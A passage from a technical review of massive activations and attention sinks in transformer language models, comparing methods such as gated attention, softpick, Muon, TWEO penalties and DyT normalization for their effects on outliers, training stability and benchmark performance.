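C is a learned positive number, separate for each head, that starts at the typical squared length of a value vector. The formula hardly changes long vectors but strongly shrinks short ones. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If |v|² is 1 per cent of C, at most about 3 per cent of the gradient passes back.

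In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the first token's gradient from about 40.3 to 5.6 times the average for nearby tokens. Attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. Massive activations became much smaller in this model and in one with a billion parameters.

V-scale also shrinks the values the model uses to make predictions, which could itself affect massive activations. To rule this out, Chen, Lin and Yao trained a control model in which V-scale changed only the gradients. Massive activations fell by a similar amount, and substantial attention sinks remained. This is good evidence that gradients help cause massive activations during training.

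The smaller activations did little harm to the finished model. In a one-billion-parameter model, WikiText perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it, and V-scale raised average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.62 to 52.23 per cent. Accuracy at finding one of several facts hidden in a 2,048-token text rose from 65.0 to 71.6 per cent. Results on a harder version of the test with a single hidden fact were mixed, and some quantized models that had been extended to longer texts did worse with V-scale.

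But V-scale provides another way to limit the gradients, so the experiment does not show that training needs massive activations to remain stable. A stricter test would keep the gradient sinks and prevent only the massive activations. The capping experiments by Qiu and colleagues come close. With a low cap, models diverged under standard attention but not under gated attention, which can also limit gradients. The rescaling explanation predicts the same result, so these runs can't distinguish it from the gradient explanation.

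Gradient sinks also can't be the only cause of massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that a change called softmax-1 removes the attention sink but leaves massive activations in place. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which is equivalent to giving each head an extra key and value fixed at zero. The 7B models trained only on later positions also support this conclusion, because they had few sinks but even larger activations than usual.

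### What gates do to gradients

Gated attention can also limit a sink's gradient. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, show that each token's contribution passes back through that token's gate:

gradient(vₛ) = sum of aₜₛ (Gₜ ⊙ gₜ) over token s and all later tokens

Gₜ contains the gate's factors, all between 0 and 1, and gₜ is now the gradient after the gate. A nearly closed gate therefore blocks most of a token's contribution, even if the token still attends strongly to the sink.

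To test this, Kim and colleagues trained two versions of Pythia-410M on 15 billion tokens each:

| Average across layers | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| First token's value gradient, relative to the average for other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67.4 |

The gated model also had a lower WikiText perplexity, 27.99 compared with 29.53. In a version with 2.8 billion parameters, the gradient ratio fell even more, from 28.2 to 4.3.

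Gates reduce both the attention to the first token and the gradient that passes back to it from each later token. To isolate the second effect, Kim and colleagues recalculated the first token's gradient in a gated model with about a billion parameters as if every gate were fully open, keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients the same. The actual gradient was far smaller than the recalculated one across the layers.

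Kim and colleagues use spectral analysis to study how gates change the attention output. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs can share a pattern that follows the sink's attention weights. This pattern appears as an unusually large eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which records how similar the outputs at different tokens are. They call this eigenvalue a spectral spike.

With every feature on the same scale, patterns closely aligned with sinks kept 74 per cent of their variance after gating, compared with 94.5 per cent for weakly aligned patterns. Without this scaling, the gates reduced the energy of both groups to less than 5 per cent. The gates therefore weaken almost everything, but they also change the patterns' relative strength so that sinks stand out less.

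The gradient result concerns training, while the spectral result also applies to the finished model. Neither proves that lower gradients caused the smaller massive activations, because the gated model also had weaker sinks. V-scale better separates the effects of lower gradients and weaker sinks. Kim and colleagues call their gradient result local, meaning it shows what a gate does to a given gradient but does not explain the whole course of training.

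### How massive activations grow and settle

The gradient explanation covers why massive activations grow but not why they stop growing. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* identifies weight decay as one limit on their growth. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, so a large activation lasts only if other updates keep restoring the weights that produce it.

To test the effect of weight decay, the researchers took a 51-million-parameter model near its peak activation size and trained it for another 8,000 steps. Without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11 per cent with a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent with a falling one. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off with the constant learning rate.

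In other runs, the researchers varied the strength of weight decay, λ, from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so four times as much weight decay roughly halved it. A simple balance can explain this. Suppose that the push to grow weakens as c/m when the activation has size m, while weight decay pulls it down by λm. Growth stops when

c/m = λm, or m = √(c/λ)

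The researchers chose the form c/m to match the measured peaks, so the formula describes the result but does not test the explanation independently.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also affects this balance. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients were too weak to maintain the large dimensions against weight decay. But AdamW, a common optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so small gradients that keep pointing the same way can still produce large updates. With this adjustment, the updates were strong enough to offset the decay.

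The dimensions with the largest activations can differ between training runs. The largest activation was in dimension 207 in one run of the 51-million-parameter model and in dimension 263 in another. Three versions of Pythia-410M with different random starts had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. In the default version, the three largest dimensions had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

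Over time, fewer dimensions carried most of the vector's size. In Pythia-410M, the top three accounted for 55 per cent of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at the end of training. Removing those three and changing nothing else would reduce the root-mean-square size by about a third at step 16,000 and by about 90 per cent at the end. Protection against large gradients therefore comes to depend on very few values.

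At first, these dimensions can partly replace one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three reduced average attention to the first token by at most 1.5 percentage points, but removing all three reduced it by 8 points. In the 51-million-parameter model, the gradient also depended on the vector's total size rather than on any particular dimension. Removing the largest activation changed that size by only about 5 per cent.

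The strongest sign that outliers are useful during training comes from an experiment on the 51-million-parameter model. The researchers set the weights that produce the massive activation to zero, then trained the model for another 200 to 300 steps, and the massive activation grew back. When they doubled those weights instead, it shrank towards its earlier size.

Training therefore restored the outlier, independently of weight decay, in a model that had already developed around it. But this does not show that a new model would need an outlier. Comparing the final losses of models trained with different amounts of weight decay would help show whether models with smaller peaks perform worse.

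### When outliers make training less stable

Outliers can also cause training to fail, especially when a model uses FP8, an 8-bit number format with a narrow range. *TWEO* (2025) reports that activations above 1,000 can overflow this range and make the loss explode. Adding a penalty for extreme activations prevented this.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes early experiments with severe outliers in both activations and gradients at the layer that computes queries, keys and values. These outliers grew in deeper layers. Normalizing the queries and keys suppressed them, improved stability and reduced FP8 errors.

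*Apertus* (2025), a report on another family of language models, provides less direct evidence. The developers switched an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 late in training, but switched back when the loss rose substantially after about 300 billion more tokens. In separate work, they made FP8 training more stable by moving the normalization steps, which also greatly reduced outliers. They did not show that outliers had caused the earlier rise in loss.

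Instability at high learning rates also occurs outside FP8 experiments. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.008, the standard model diverged, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08. At a lower rate of 0.0053, the standard model trained without diverging but reached a worse perplexity of 7.36.

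The standard model could form outliers, but they did not keep its training stable at the higher learning rate. The comparison does not prove that outliers made the standard model unstable, because gates change more than the size of activations.

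## Do models trained without outliers perform as well?

Models trained without massive activations can perform as well as ordinary ones, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. Seven-billion-parameter models with altered normalization had far smaller peak activations and equal or slightly lower perplexity. Gated attention improved benchmark scores after 3.5 trillion tokens of training. Other methods remove outliers but reduce performance. Softpick, a replacement for softmax, matched the ordinary model at 340 million parameters but was clearly worse at 1.8 billion.

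### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the two models differ only in the change that suppresses outliers. They have the same number of parameters, the same training text and equally careful tuning. Attention gates add parameters, for example, so a gated model might do better just because it is larger. Using the same learning rate for both can also bias the result, because a rate that suits the ordinary model may be too high for the altered one, and lowering it for both may make the ordinary model worse.

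Researchers also have to report the kind and size of the remaining outliers, since papers use "outlier-free" loosely. Some papers give only an average over layers, which can hide a large peak in one layer.

Perplexity alone can miss a weakness in a skill that few tokens depend on, such as arithmetic or finding a fact in a long text, because it averages over all tokens. Benchmarks and long inputs test these skills more directly. Repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance, but most of these studies report a single result for each setting.

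### Early attempts

Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax shrank BERT's outliers without raising its perplexity. But according to *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024), it made models perform worse at full precision when they were transferred to new tasks or to texts of a different length.

The fixed cut-off explains the problem with length. Suppose every attention weight below 3 per cent becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives each 5 per cent, so all the weights stay above the cut-off. If it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each gets 1 per cent, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs nothing.

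The 2024 paper repaired the method by making the normalization independent of text length. Unlike the original, the repaired version also worked in causal models, which see only earlier tokens. The number of visible tokens in a causal model changes at every position, so a fixed cut-off probably causes problems within every text.

These were small experiments. Bondarenko and colleagues' causal model was the size of OPT-125m (about 125 million parameters) and processed about 12 billion tokens in sequences of 512.

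Researchers later tried changes beyond softmax. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reduced outlier dimensions by removing normalization layers and by using optimizers that do not rescale each weight's gradient separately. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used softmax-1 against attention sinks, but outlier dimensions required a separate fix, a modified optimizer called OrthoAdam.

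### Gated attention

The 2025 experiments on gated attention by Qiu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison at scale. The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token, on 400 billion tokens. Each model had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for any token.

| Version | Added parameters | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
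|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More query heads, no gate | 201 million | not reported | not reported | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| One gate per channel | 201 million | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 25 million | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |

Extra parameters cannot explain the improvement. Adding 201 million parameters as gates helped much more than adding them as query heads. Using just one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and worked nearly as well as the larger set of gates.

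But the improvement does not show that removing outliers makes a model better. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model whose gates could close only halfway, from 1 to 0.5. It kept most of its outliers: its peak activation averaged 892 across layers, and 45.1 per cent of attention went to the first token. Its perplexity still improved almost half as much as with the full gate, falling to 5.900, and its MMLU score rose to 60.05.

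Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the gate, which lets a head compute more kinds of function whether or not outliers form. A head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, takes a weighted sum of the results, and multiplies that sum by an output matrix. With only linear steps between them, the two matrices act as a single matrix whose rank is at most 128, the size of the head. Placing a gate between them removes this restriction.

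The researchers then compared two dense (not mixture-of-experts) models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one with gates and one without. They narrowed the gated model's feed-forward blocks to offset the gates' parameters, and trained both models on 3.5 trillion tokens at the same learning rate.

| Test | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| MMLU | 59.10 | 59.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.07 | 70.20 |
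| HumanEval (programming) | 34.15 | 37.80 |
| HellaSwag | 68.02 | 68.84 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 68.19 | 68.52 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 64.95 | 65.76 |

The gated model did better on every test. Most of the differences are too small for one pair of runs to establish individually, but there is no sign that the gated model performs worse. Qiu and colleagues mostly used training settings optimized for the standard model, so the settings did not favour the gated one.

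If outliers made an essential contribution that only shows after long training, the gated model should have fallen behind here. But its gates may perform the same function as outliers, so the result doesn't show that the function is unnecessary.

### Softpick

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, removed attention sinks and massive activations by replacing softmax with a function whose weights do not have to add up to one:

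weightᵢ = max(exp(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / (sum of |exp(xⱼ) − 1| over all visible tokens)

Here xᵢ is the attention score of token i. A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator, so training can still adjust its score. A head turns off completely when every token has a negative score.

Zuhri and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models of two sizes, the smaller on 52 billion tokens and the larger on 104 billion. In the smaller model, softpick reduced the largest activation from 240 to 45, and the remaining large activations were in the last layer. No head in either softpick model had an attention sink.

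| Test | 340M, softmax | 340M, softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (per word) | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 36.25 | 36.21 | 49.43 | 43.51 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.35 | 61.11 | 72.73 | 68.60 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.20 | 83.60 | 90.10 | 87.00 |
| PIQA | 66.97 | 66.59 | 73.78 | 71.27 |

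At 340 million parameters, the two perform about equally. At the larger size, softpick is worse on every test and the gap in training loss grows from 0.004 to 0.12, so results from the smaller size alone would not have revealed softpick's disadvantage.

The researchers suggest two causes. One is that irrelevant tokens reduce the weight of relevant ones. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and the irrelevant tokens each have a score of −1. The relevant token adds 147 to the denominator, and each irrelevant one adds 0.63. With 100 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets a weight of 70 per cent. With 10,000, it gets 2 per cent, and because the irrelevant tokens all get zero weight, the weights add up to only 2 per cent.

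The other possible cause is that many heads stop working. Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as dead if its output was almost exactly zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. By this measure, 9 per cent of heads were dead in the trained 340M model and 21 per cent in the 1.8B model. Switching off the dead heads in the larger model raised its WikiText perplexity only from 20.9 to 21.5, so they contributed very little. Doing the same in the smaller model raised perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so some of its dead heads must be important for the few tokens where their output isn't close to zero.

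Both explanations concern softpick itself, not the absence of outliers. Gated attention also removes most sinks, and it improved models of about the same size. Better tuning or longer training might narrow softpick's gap, since Zuhri and colleagues reused the softmax model's training settings and the number of dead heads was still falling when training ended.

### Changing the optimizer and the normalization weights

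Training can also prevent outliers without any change to attention. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, made three changes to a LLaMA-style model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- They replaced Adam with Muon for most weights. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which can favour particular dimensions. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, and uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, so every direction has equal strength.
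- They gave each RMSNorm one learned weight for the whole vector instead of one for each dimension.
- They added a learned matrix after the token vectors and another before the prediction layer. These spread large values over many dimensions. The token vectors themselves still trained with Adam.

The researchers measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is near zero for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. They compared several combinations of these changes after 100 billion tokens:

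| Version | Excess kurtosis | Mean score on ten tasks | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 11.4 |
| Muon only | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 11.4 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because both models were trained with Muon. Removing the outliers left the mean score almost unchanged and slightly lowered perplexity. Adding only one of the other two changes to Muon was not enough to remove the outliers, and left the kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on the change.

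Park and colleagues do not report the size of the largest activation, but a kurtosis of 0.04 makes a massive one unlikely. If four million activations have a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 100 adds about 25 to the kurtosis. They also searched for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean and found no massive ones, though attention sinks remained.

After a trillion tokens of training, the result was less favourable to the outlier-free model, which averaged 44.4 against the Adam model's 45.9. It did worse on nine of the ten tasks, with the largest gaps in school mathematics (10.5 against 14.5) and common-sense questions (37.6 against 40.6).

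This could mean that outliers become more useful as training goes on. But the trillion-token comparison has no model trained with Muon alone, so the loss could also come from the optimizer or its tuning. Adam's learning rate was ten times Muon's, and rates for different optimizers are hard to match. Qiu and colleagues' gated model trained on more than three times as much text without falling behind, which makes it less likely that long training generally requires outliers.

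Quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits reversed the ranking, with the Adam model falling to 26.5 and the outlier-free model only to 35.7. But special quantization methods recover much of what the Adam model loses. Compared with simple rounding, the best method that Park and colleagues tried lowered the Adam model's WikiText perplexity from 14,476 to 14.94 and the outlier-free model's from 46 to 13.66.

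### Penalizing large activations

*TWEO* leaves the architecture and the optimizer alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = 0.01 × average of (|activation| / 3)⁴

The average covers the outputs of all the model's layers. Because of the fourth power, one value of 1,000 among a million activations adds about 120 to a loss that is normally around 3, while one value of 20 adds only 0.00002. This is probably why the penalty pushes peaks down to about 20 but no further.

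The researchers tested it on GPT-2 models of several sizes. The perplexities below come from training in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent very large numbers.

| Parameters | Ordinary perplexity | Perplexity with penalty | Ordinary peak during training | Peak with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 20.04 | 18.68 | 823 | 17 |
| 350 million | 16.77 | 15.18 | 24,563 | 19 |
| 774 million | 14.78 | 13.79 | 32,361 | 18 |
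| 1.6 billion | 13.84 | 12.39 | 32,889 | 19 |

Perplexity fell by 7 to 10 per cent, a surprisingly large improvement for a penalty that barely affects ordinary activations. Weak baselines may partly explain it. A note to these results mentions collapsed training runs, apparently in the ordinary models with 350 and 774 million parameters. If so, those models' scores come from the best point before the collapse. The results are good evidence that these models don't need large peaks, but weaker evidence that the penalty improves a well-trained model.

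For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, *TWEO* reports only FP8 results. The ordinary models fail in that format, with perplexities of 77 and 67, while the penalized models score about 12. This shows that the penalty makes FP8 training possible, but not how the penalized models would compare with ordinary models of the same size that had trained successfully.

The image experiments have sounder baselines. In five image classifiers, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In one, Swin-B, it reduced the largest activation during training from 4,824 to 23, while accuracy fell from 83.5 to 83.4 per cent. Image models may use outliers differently from language models, so these experiments support the language results only indirectly.

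Owen and colleagues' weight rescaling also fits this pattern. It lowered the peak activation and raised the mean score of their billion-parameter model, both alone and combined with the explicit key-value bias. Shrinking weights and shrinking activations are closely related, so rescaling might help training for reasons unconnected with outliers.

### Changing normalization in 7B models

The largest ordinary models in these comparisons come from Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-style 7B models with four kinds of normalization:

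| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, query-key version | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the output joins the residual stream. If its learned weights are 1, a block can add at most 64 to any entry, so reaching a peak of 3,818 would require about 60 of the model's 64 blocks to add the maximum to the same entry. The query-key version normalizes only the queries and keys at the input of attention.

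All three alternatives matched or slightly improved on the ordinary model's perplexity. The peak of 520 may still count as massive, depending on the median, but the peak of 92 does not. The query-key version is therefore the clearest case here of a 7B model with no massive activations and about the same perplexity as its ordinary counterpart. Attention sinks usually accompany massive activations, but they remained common in all three models.

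Sandwich norm also did well in the gated attention study, where Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. When they raised the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008, the ordinary model's perplexity worsened from 7.42 to 9.20, while a model with sandwich norm reached 7.41 at the higher rate. The sandwich norm model also matched the ordinary model's best scores on most benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues did not report how large its activations were.

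Shangwen Sun and colleagues report perplexity for the 7B models but no benchmark scores, so they could have missed a loss in a particular skill. The amount of training is also unclear. The main text gives 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each amount to 10 billion. If the smaller figure is right, training may have been too short to reveal a difference that emerges late.

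### Why DyT looks free in one study and costly in another

DyT slightly improved the 7B model but did serious damage to the two-billion-parameter model in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Little or no cost | Large cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Reported training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with DyT | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
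| Learning rate of the ordinary model | 0.0003 | more than 0.004 |
| Change in loss with DyT | about −0.01 | +0.252 |

The most likely explanation is the learning rate, although neither study tested this. DyT converged at only one learning rate in the 2B experiments, and the 7B model used an even lower one, so it may have stayed within the range where DyT is stable.

The choice of learning rate also affects the ordinary models. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried five rates with their ordinary 7B model and got its best perplexity, 10.0, at 0.0006. DyT reached the same perplexity at 0.0003, so at this size the ordinary model gained little from a higher rate. The ordinary 2B model trained at a far higher rate, as smaller models often can, but DyT could not train at that rate.

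In the same 7B experiments, cutting the ordinary model's learning rate to a quarter of its usual value raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of about 0.16 in the loss. The 2B DyT model trained at less than an eighth of its ordinary counterpart's learning rate. If the 7B result is a rough guide, the low rate could account for much of the 0.252 gap, even if the lack of outliers did no harm.

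The 2B DyT model did better with gated attention, which let it train at higher learning rates. But gates also give the model another way to rescale its activations, so this improvement doesn't show whether the gap came from the low learning rate or from DyT itself. Training the ordinary 2B model at a learning rate of 0.0005 would separate the two. The low learning rate would explain the gap if the ordinary model's loss rose by about 0.25, whereas little or no change would mean that DyT caused it.

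On this reading, DyT's disadvantage is that it makes training less stable. A 7B model can evidently learn well without RMSNorm or very large activations if the learning rate is low enough. Model size, the tuning of DyT's own parameters and the uncertain token count of the 7B runs could also contribute to the disagreement.

### Do larger outliers go with better models?

If outliers did essential work, models with larger ones might be expected to predict better. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that peak size varies largely independently of perplexity. They changed one training setting at a time in the ordinary 7B model:

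| Setting | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (learning rate 0.0003) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 2,723 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Shorter gradient memory in AdamW (β₂ = 0.9) | 10.1 | 2,832 |
| Longer gradient memory in AdamW (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 1,855 |

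The learning-rate results taken alone suggest the opposite, since the better models in those rows have larger peaks. This is probably because a well-chosen learning rate lets every part of the model develop further, including the outliers. The other rows don't follow this pattern. Turning off weight decay more than tripled the peak and made perplexity worse, while a shorter gradient memory cut the peak by a quarter and left perplexity unchanged. The standard model's perplexity also improved from 10.1 to 9.5 when it trained on twice as many tokens, even though its peak halved.

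Every model in this table still has a peak above 1,000. Normalization largely removes the differences between peaks this large, so outliers could be useful even if their exact size hardly matters. The experiments with altered normalization are better evidence because they lower the peak enough to change what the next block receives.

### Long texts

Attention sinks keep distant tokens from adding noise, so tests on long texts may reveal harm from removing them that other tests miss. Qiu and colleagues had trained their 1.7B models on 3.5 trillion tokens, and they continued training on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000. They then used YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position information, to extend the maximum text length to 128,000 tokens. The scores are from RULER, a collection of tasks such as finding facts in long texts.

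| Text length | Standard | Gated | Standard, extended | Gated, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the YaRN extension, the two models performed almost equally well at 32,000 tokens, so sinks and massive activations neither helped nor hurt much at lengths the models had trained on. The large gap appeared only after the extension, and it included lengths that both models had previously handled well.

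Qiu and colleagues suggest that the standard model's sinks depend on the original position information and adapt badly when it changes, whereas the gates depend mainly on the current token's vector. They do not test this explanation directly. Gated models withstand this kind of extension better, but a standard model and a gated model both trained at 128,000 tokens from the start might perform equally well.

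Softpick showed no such advantage, so removing sinks does not in itself make a model better at long texts. Softpick can give tokens exactly zero attention, which should in theory help a model ignore irrelevant text. But when Zuhri and colleagues hid a passkey in texts of about 2,000 tokens, the softpick model found it 91 per cent of the time and the softmax model 97 per cent. Softpick was slightly ahead at about 3,000 tokens, with 75 per cent against 73, and behind again at about 4,200, with 66.5 per cent against 70.5.

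### What remains untested

The comparisons cover either large models or long training, but not both. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 100 billion tokens, and the 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion. The dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had only 1.7 billion parameters. Softpick's disadvantage appeared only in the larger of two models, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

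Released models add evidence at more sizes, but they lack a matched comparison. Qwen3-Next shows that a large model can be capable without massive activations, though it still has outlier dimensions. Nobody outside the company can tell from the finished model whether an ordinary version with the same data and tuning would have been better.

Most of the published scores come from general knowledge questions, short reasoning problems and perplexity. They give little evidence about abilities that develop in later training, such as following complicated instructions or working through a task over many steps. The longest inputs in the matched comparisons were 128,000 tokens, which is longer than any text either model had trained on.

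## Where does the work go when outliers are suppressed?

When researchers suppress outliers, other parts of the model often take over some of what the outliers did. An attention sink can move to an added key, and several recent open-weight models have gates or learned sink scores that can do the same job. Two 2026 studies report that outliers, or the weight patterns that sustain them, persist even when researchers redesign the model to prevent outliers. But both studies also include models that performed about as well or better with much smaller outliers, so the evidence that the outliers are needed is weak.

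### Signs that a function has moved

If a model performs well without outliers, what they did may be unnecessary, or another component may be doing it instead. Finding that the outlier reappears elsewhere, or that a new component starts to have the same measurable effect, would suggest that the work has moved.

The explicit key in Gu and colleagues' small models meets this standard, because sinks formed on that key instead of at the first token. PreAffine does something similar for outlier dimensions by moving the large number from the residual stream into a learned weight.

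Peng and colleagues used a modified attention mask that strengthened the first-token sink while making the hidden states much smaller, so researchers have to track sinks and massive activations separately. An outlier that reappears elsewhere may be a side effect of training with no function. To show that it still has one, researchers would have to remove it from its new place and find that this does more damage than removing ordinary values.

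### A protected channel for the model's output

Blocks store intermediate results in the residual stream, and the model also computes its prediction from it at the end. Outliers might be a makeshift way to keep something stable in a stream that every block changes. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Maruthi Vemula tested this idea by giving the model a separate place for its prediction.

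The design, Ledger Residuals, splits the stream in two. Blocks write to a scratch stream D and can also erase from it. A protected stream C starts at zero and only accumulates:

Cₗ = Cₗ₋₁ + cₗ · P(Dₗ)

Here l is the block number, cₗ is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts by copying its input. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone. The blocks' input is mostly D, with a little of C mixed in.

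Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and took three measurements of the most prominent dimension in each stream. The size ratio is that dimension's average magnitude over all tokens divided by the median dimension's. Persistence is the share of layers in which the dimension is the largest. Start-token concentration is the dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

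| 290-million-parameter model | Size ratio | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Standard with query-key normalization | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

The protected stream developed an outlier that was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. The 160-million-parameter model gave a similar result, with a concentration of 3.04. Vemula then made the penalty for writing to C six times stronger, expecting that this might keep the outlier out, but its persistence rose from 0.58 to 0.96. Vemula concludes that outliers are functional, because models rebuild them in whichever stream they use for prediction.

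A simpler explanation may be that the outlier in C is copied from D, the scratch stream. C is a running sum of copies of D, and the outliers in both streams are in dimension 22. The stronger penalty could also raise persistence automatically, because if the model seldom writes to C, the stream hardly changes from layer to layer and the same dimension stays the largest.

The outlier in C also has no obvious function. Attention reads mainly from D, so the first token's vector in C affects little except the prediction of the second token.

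These are not clearly massive activations either. The standard model's outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. At the first token, the outliers are roughly 29 times the median in the standard model and 24 to 30 times in the protected stream, estimated by multiplying the size ratio by the concentration. The usual threshold for a massive activation is about 1,000 times the median.

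The result for query-key normalization is the hardest to reconcile with Vemula's reading. Normalization shrank the outlier about fourfold and nearly eliminated it at the first token, yet the model predicted about as well as the other three versions. Perplexity ranged only from 55.4 to 57.7 across the four, and storing the weights in 4 bits raised it by about 1.3 per cent in each. If the first-token outlier did important work, the normalized model must have done that work some other way.

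These tests could have missed a modest difference. Vemula trained each version once and quantized only the weights, although large activations mainly cause problems when the activations are quantized. The 290-million-parameter models also predicted worse than the smaller ones, which had a perplexity of about 41. This suggests that the larger models were trained too briefly for their size.

### Outliers that follow softmax attention

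Hybrid attention models give better evidence that outliers appear where a particular component uses them. Most of their layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, and a few use ordinary softmax attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that activations at the sink token rise sharply just before each softmax layer. In the example they traced in detail, the softmax layer then cancelled most of the spike with an update of the opposite sign.

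To test whether the spike depends on the softmax layer or on depth, they trained 340-million-parameter models with one softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, and found that the spike moved with the layer. When softmax layers are closer together, the activations stay high between them, and the pattern approaches the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

The spikes also matter to the finished models. Su and colleagues took six hybrid models without gates on their softmax layers and set the first token's four largest values to zero before each of those layers:

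| Average of six models | Normal | Four largest values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on ten tasks | 51.6% | 29.4% |
| PIQA | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| Hardest test of finding a hidden fact | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 11.6 | 20.1 |

In two of the models, they also deleted four random values, which had little effect. They then repeated the main deletion while holding RMSNorm's divisor at its original value, so that the other entries kept their usual size. Substantial losses remained. This control is useful because some of the damage from zero ablation in the LLaMA2 experiments could have come from RMSNorm enlarging the other entries.

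Adding gates to the softmax layers during training made the spikes much smaller, but a weak peak remained in the same place. Qwen3.5, a released family of gated hybrid models, shows the same layout. The gates may replace only part of the spikes' function, or the remaining peak may be a harmless leftover. Deleting that peak in a gated model and in an otherwise identical ungated one would help show which explanation is right.

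### Blocks that write to an outlier but read it weakly

A massive activation usually lasts through most of a model, although any later block could in principle subtract it. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to "read-blindness", meaning that later blocks have small weights for reading the massive coordinates but ordinary weights for writing to them, so they keep adding to values that barely affect what they compute.

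They score how weakly a weight matrix reads coordinate k as

blindness = 1 / (1 + sₖ / s̄)

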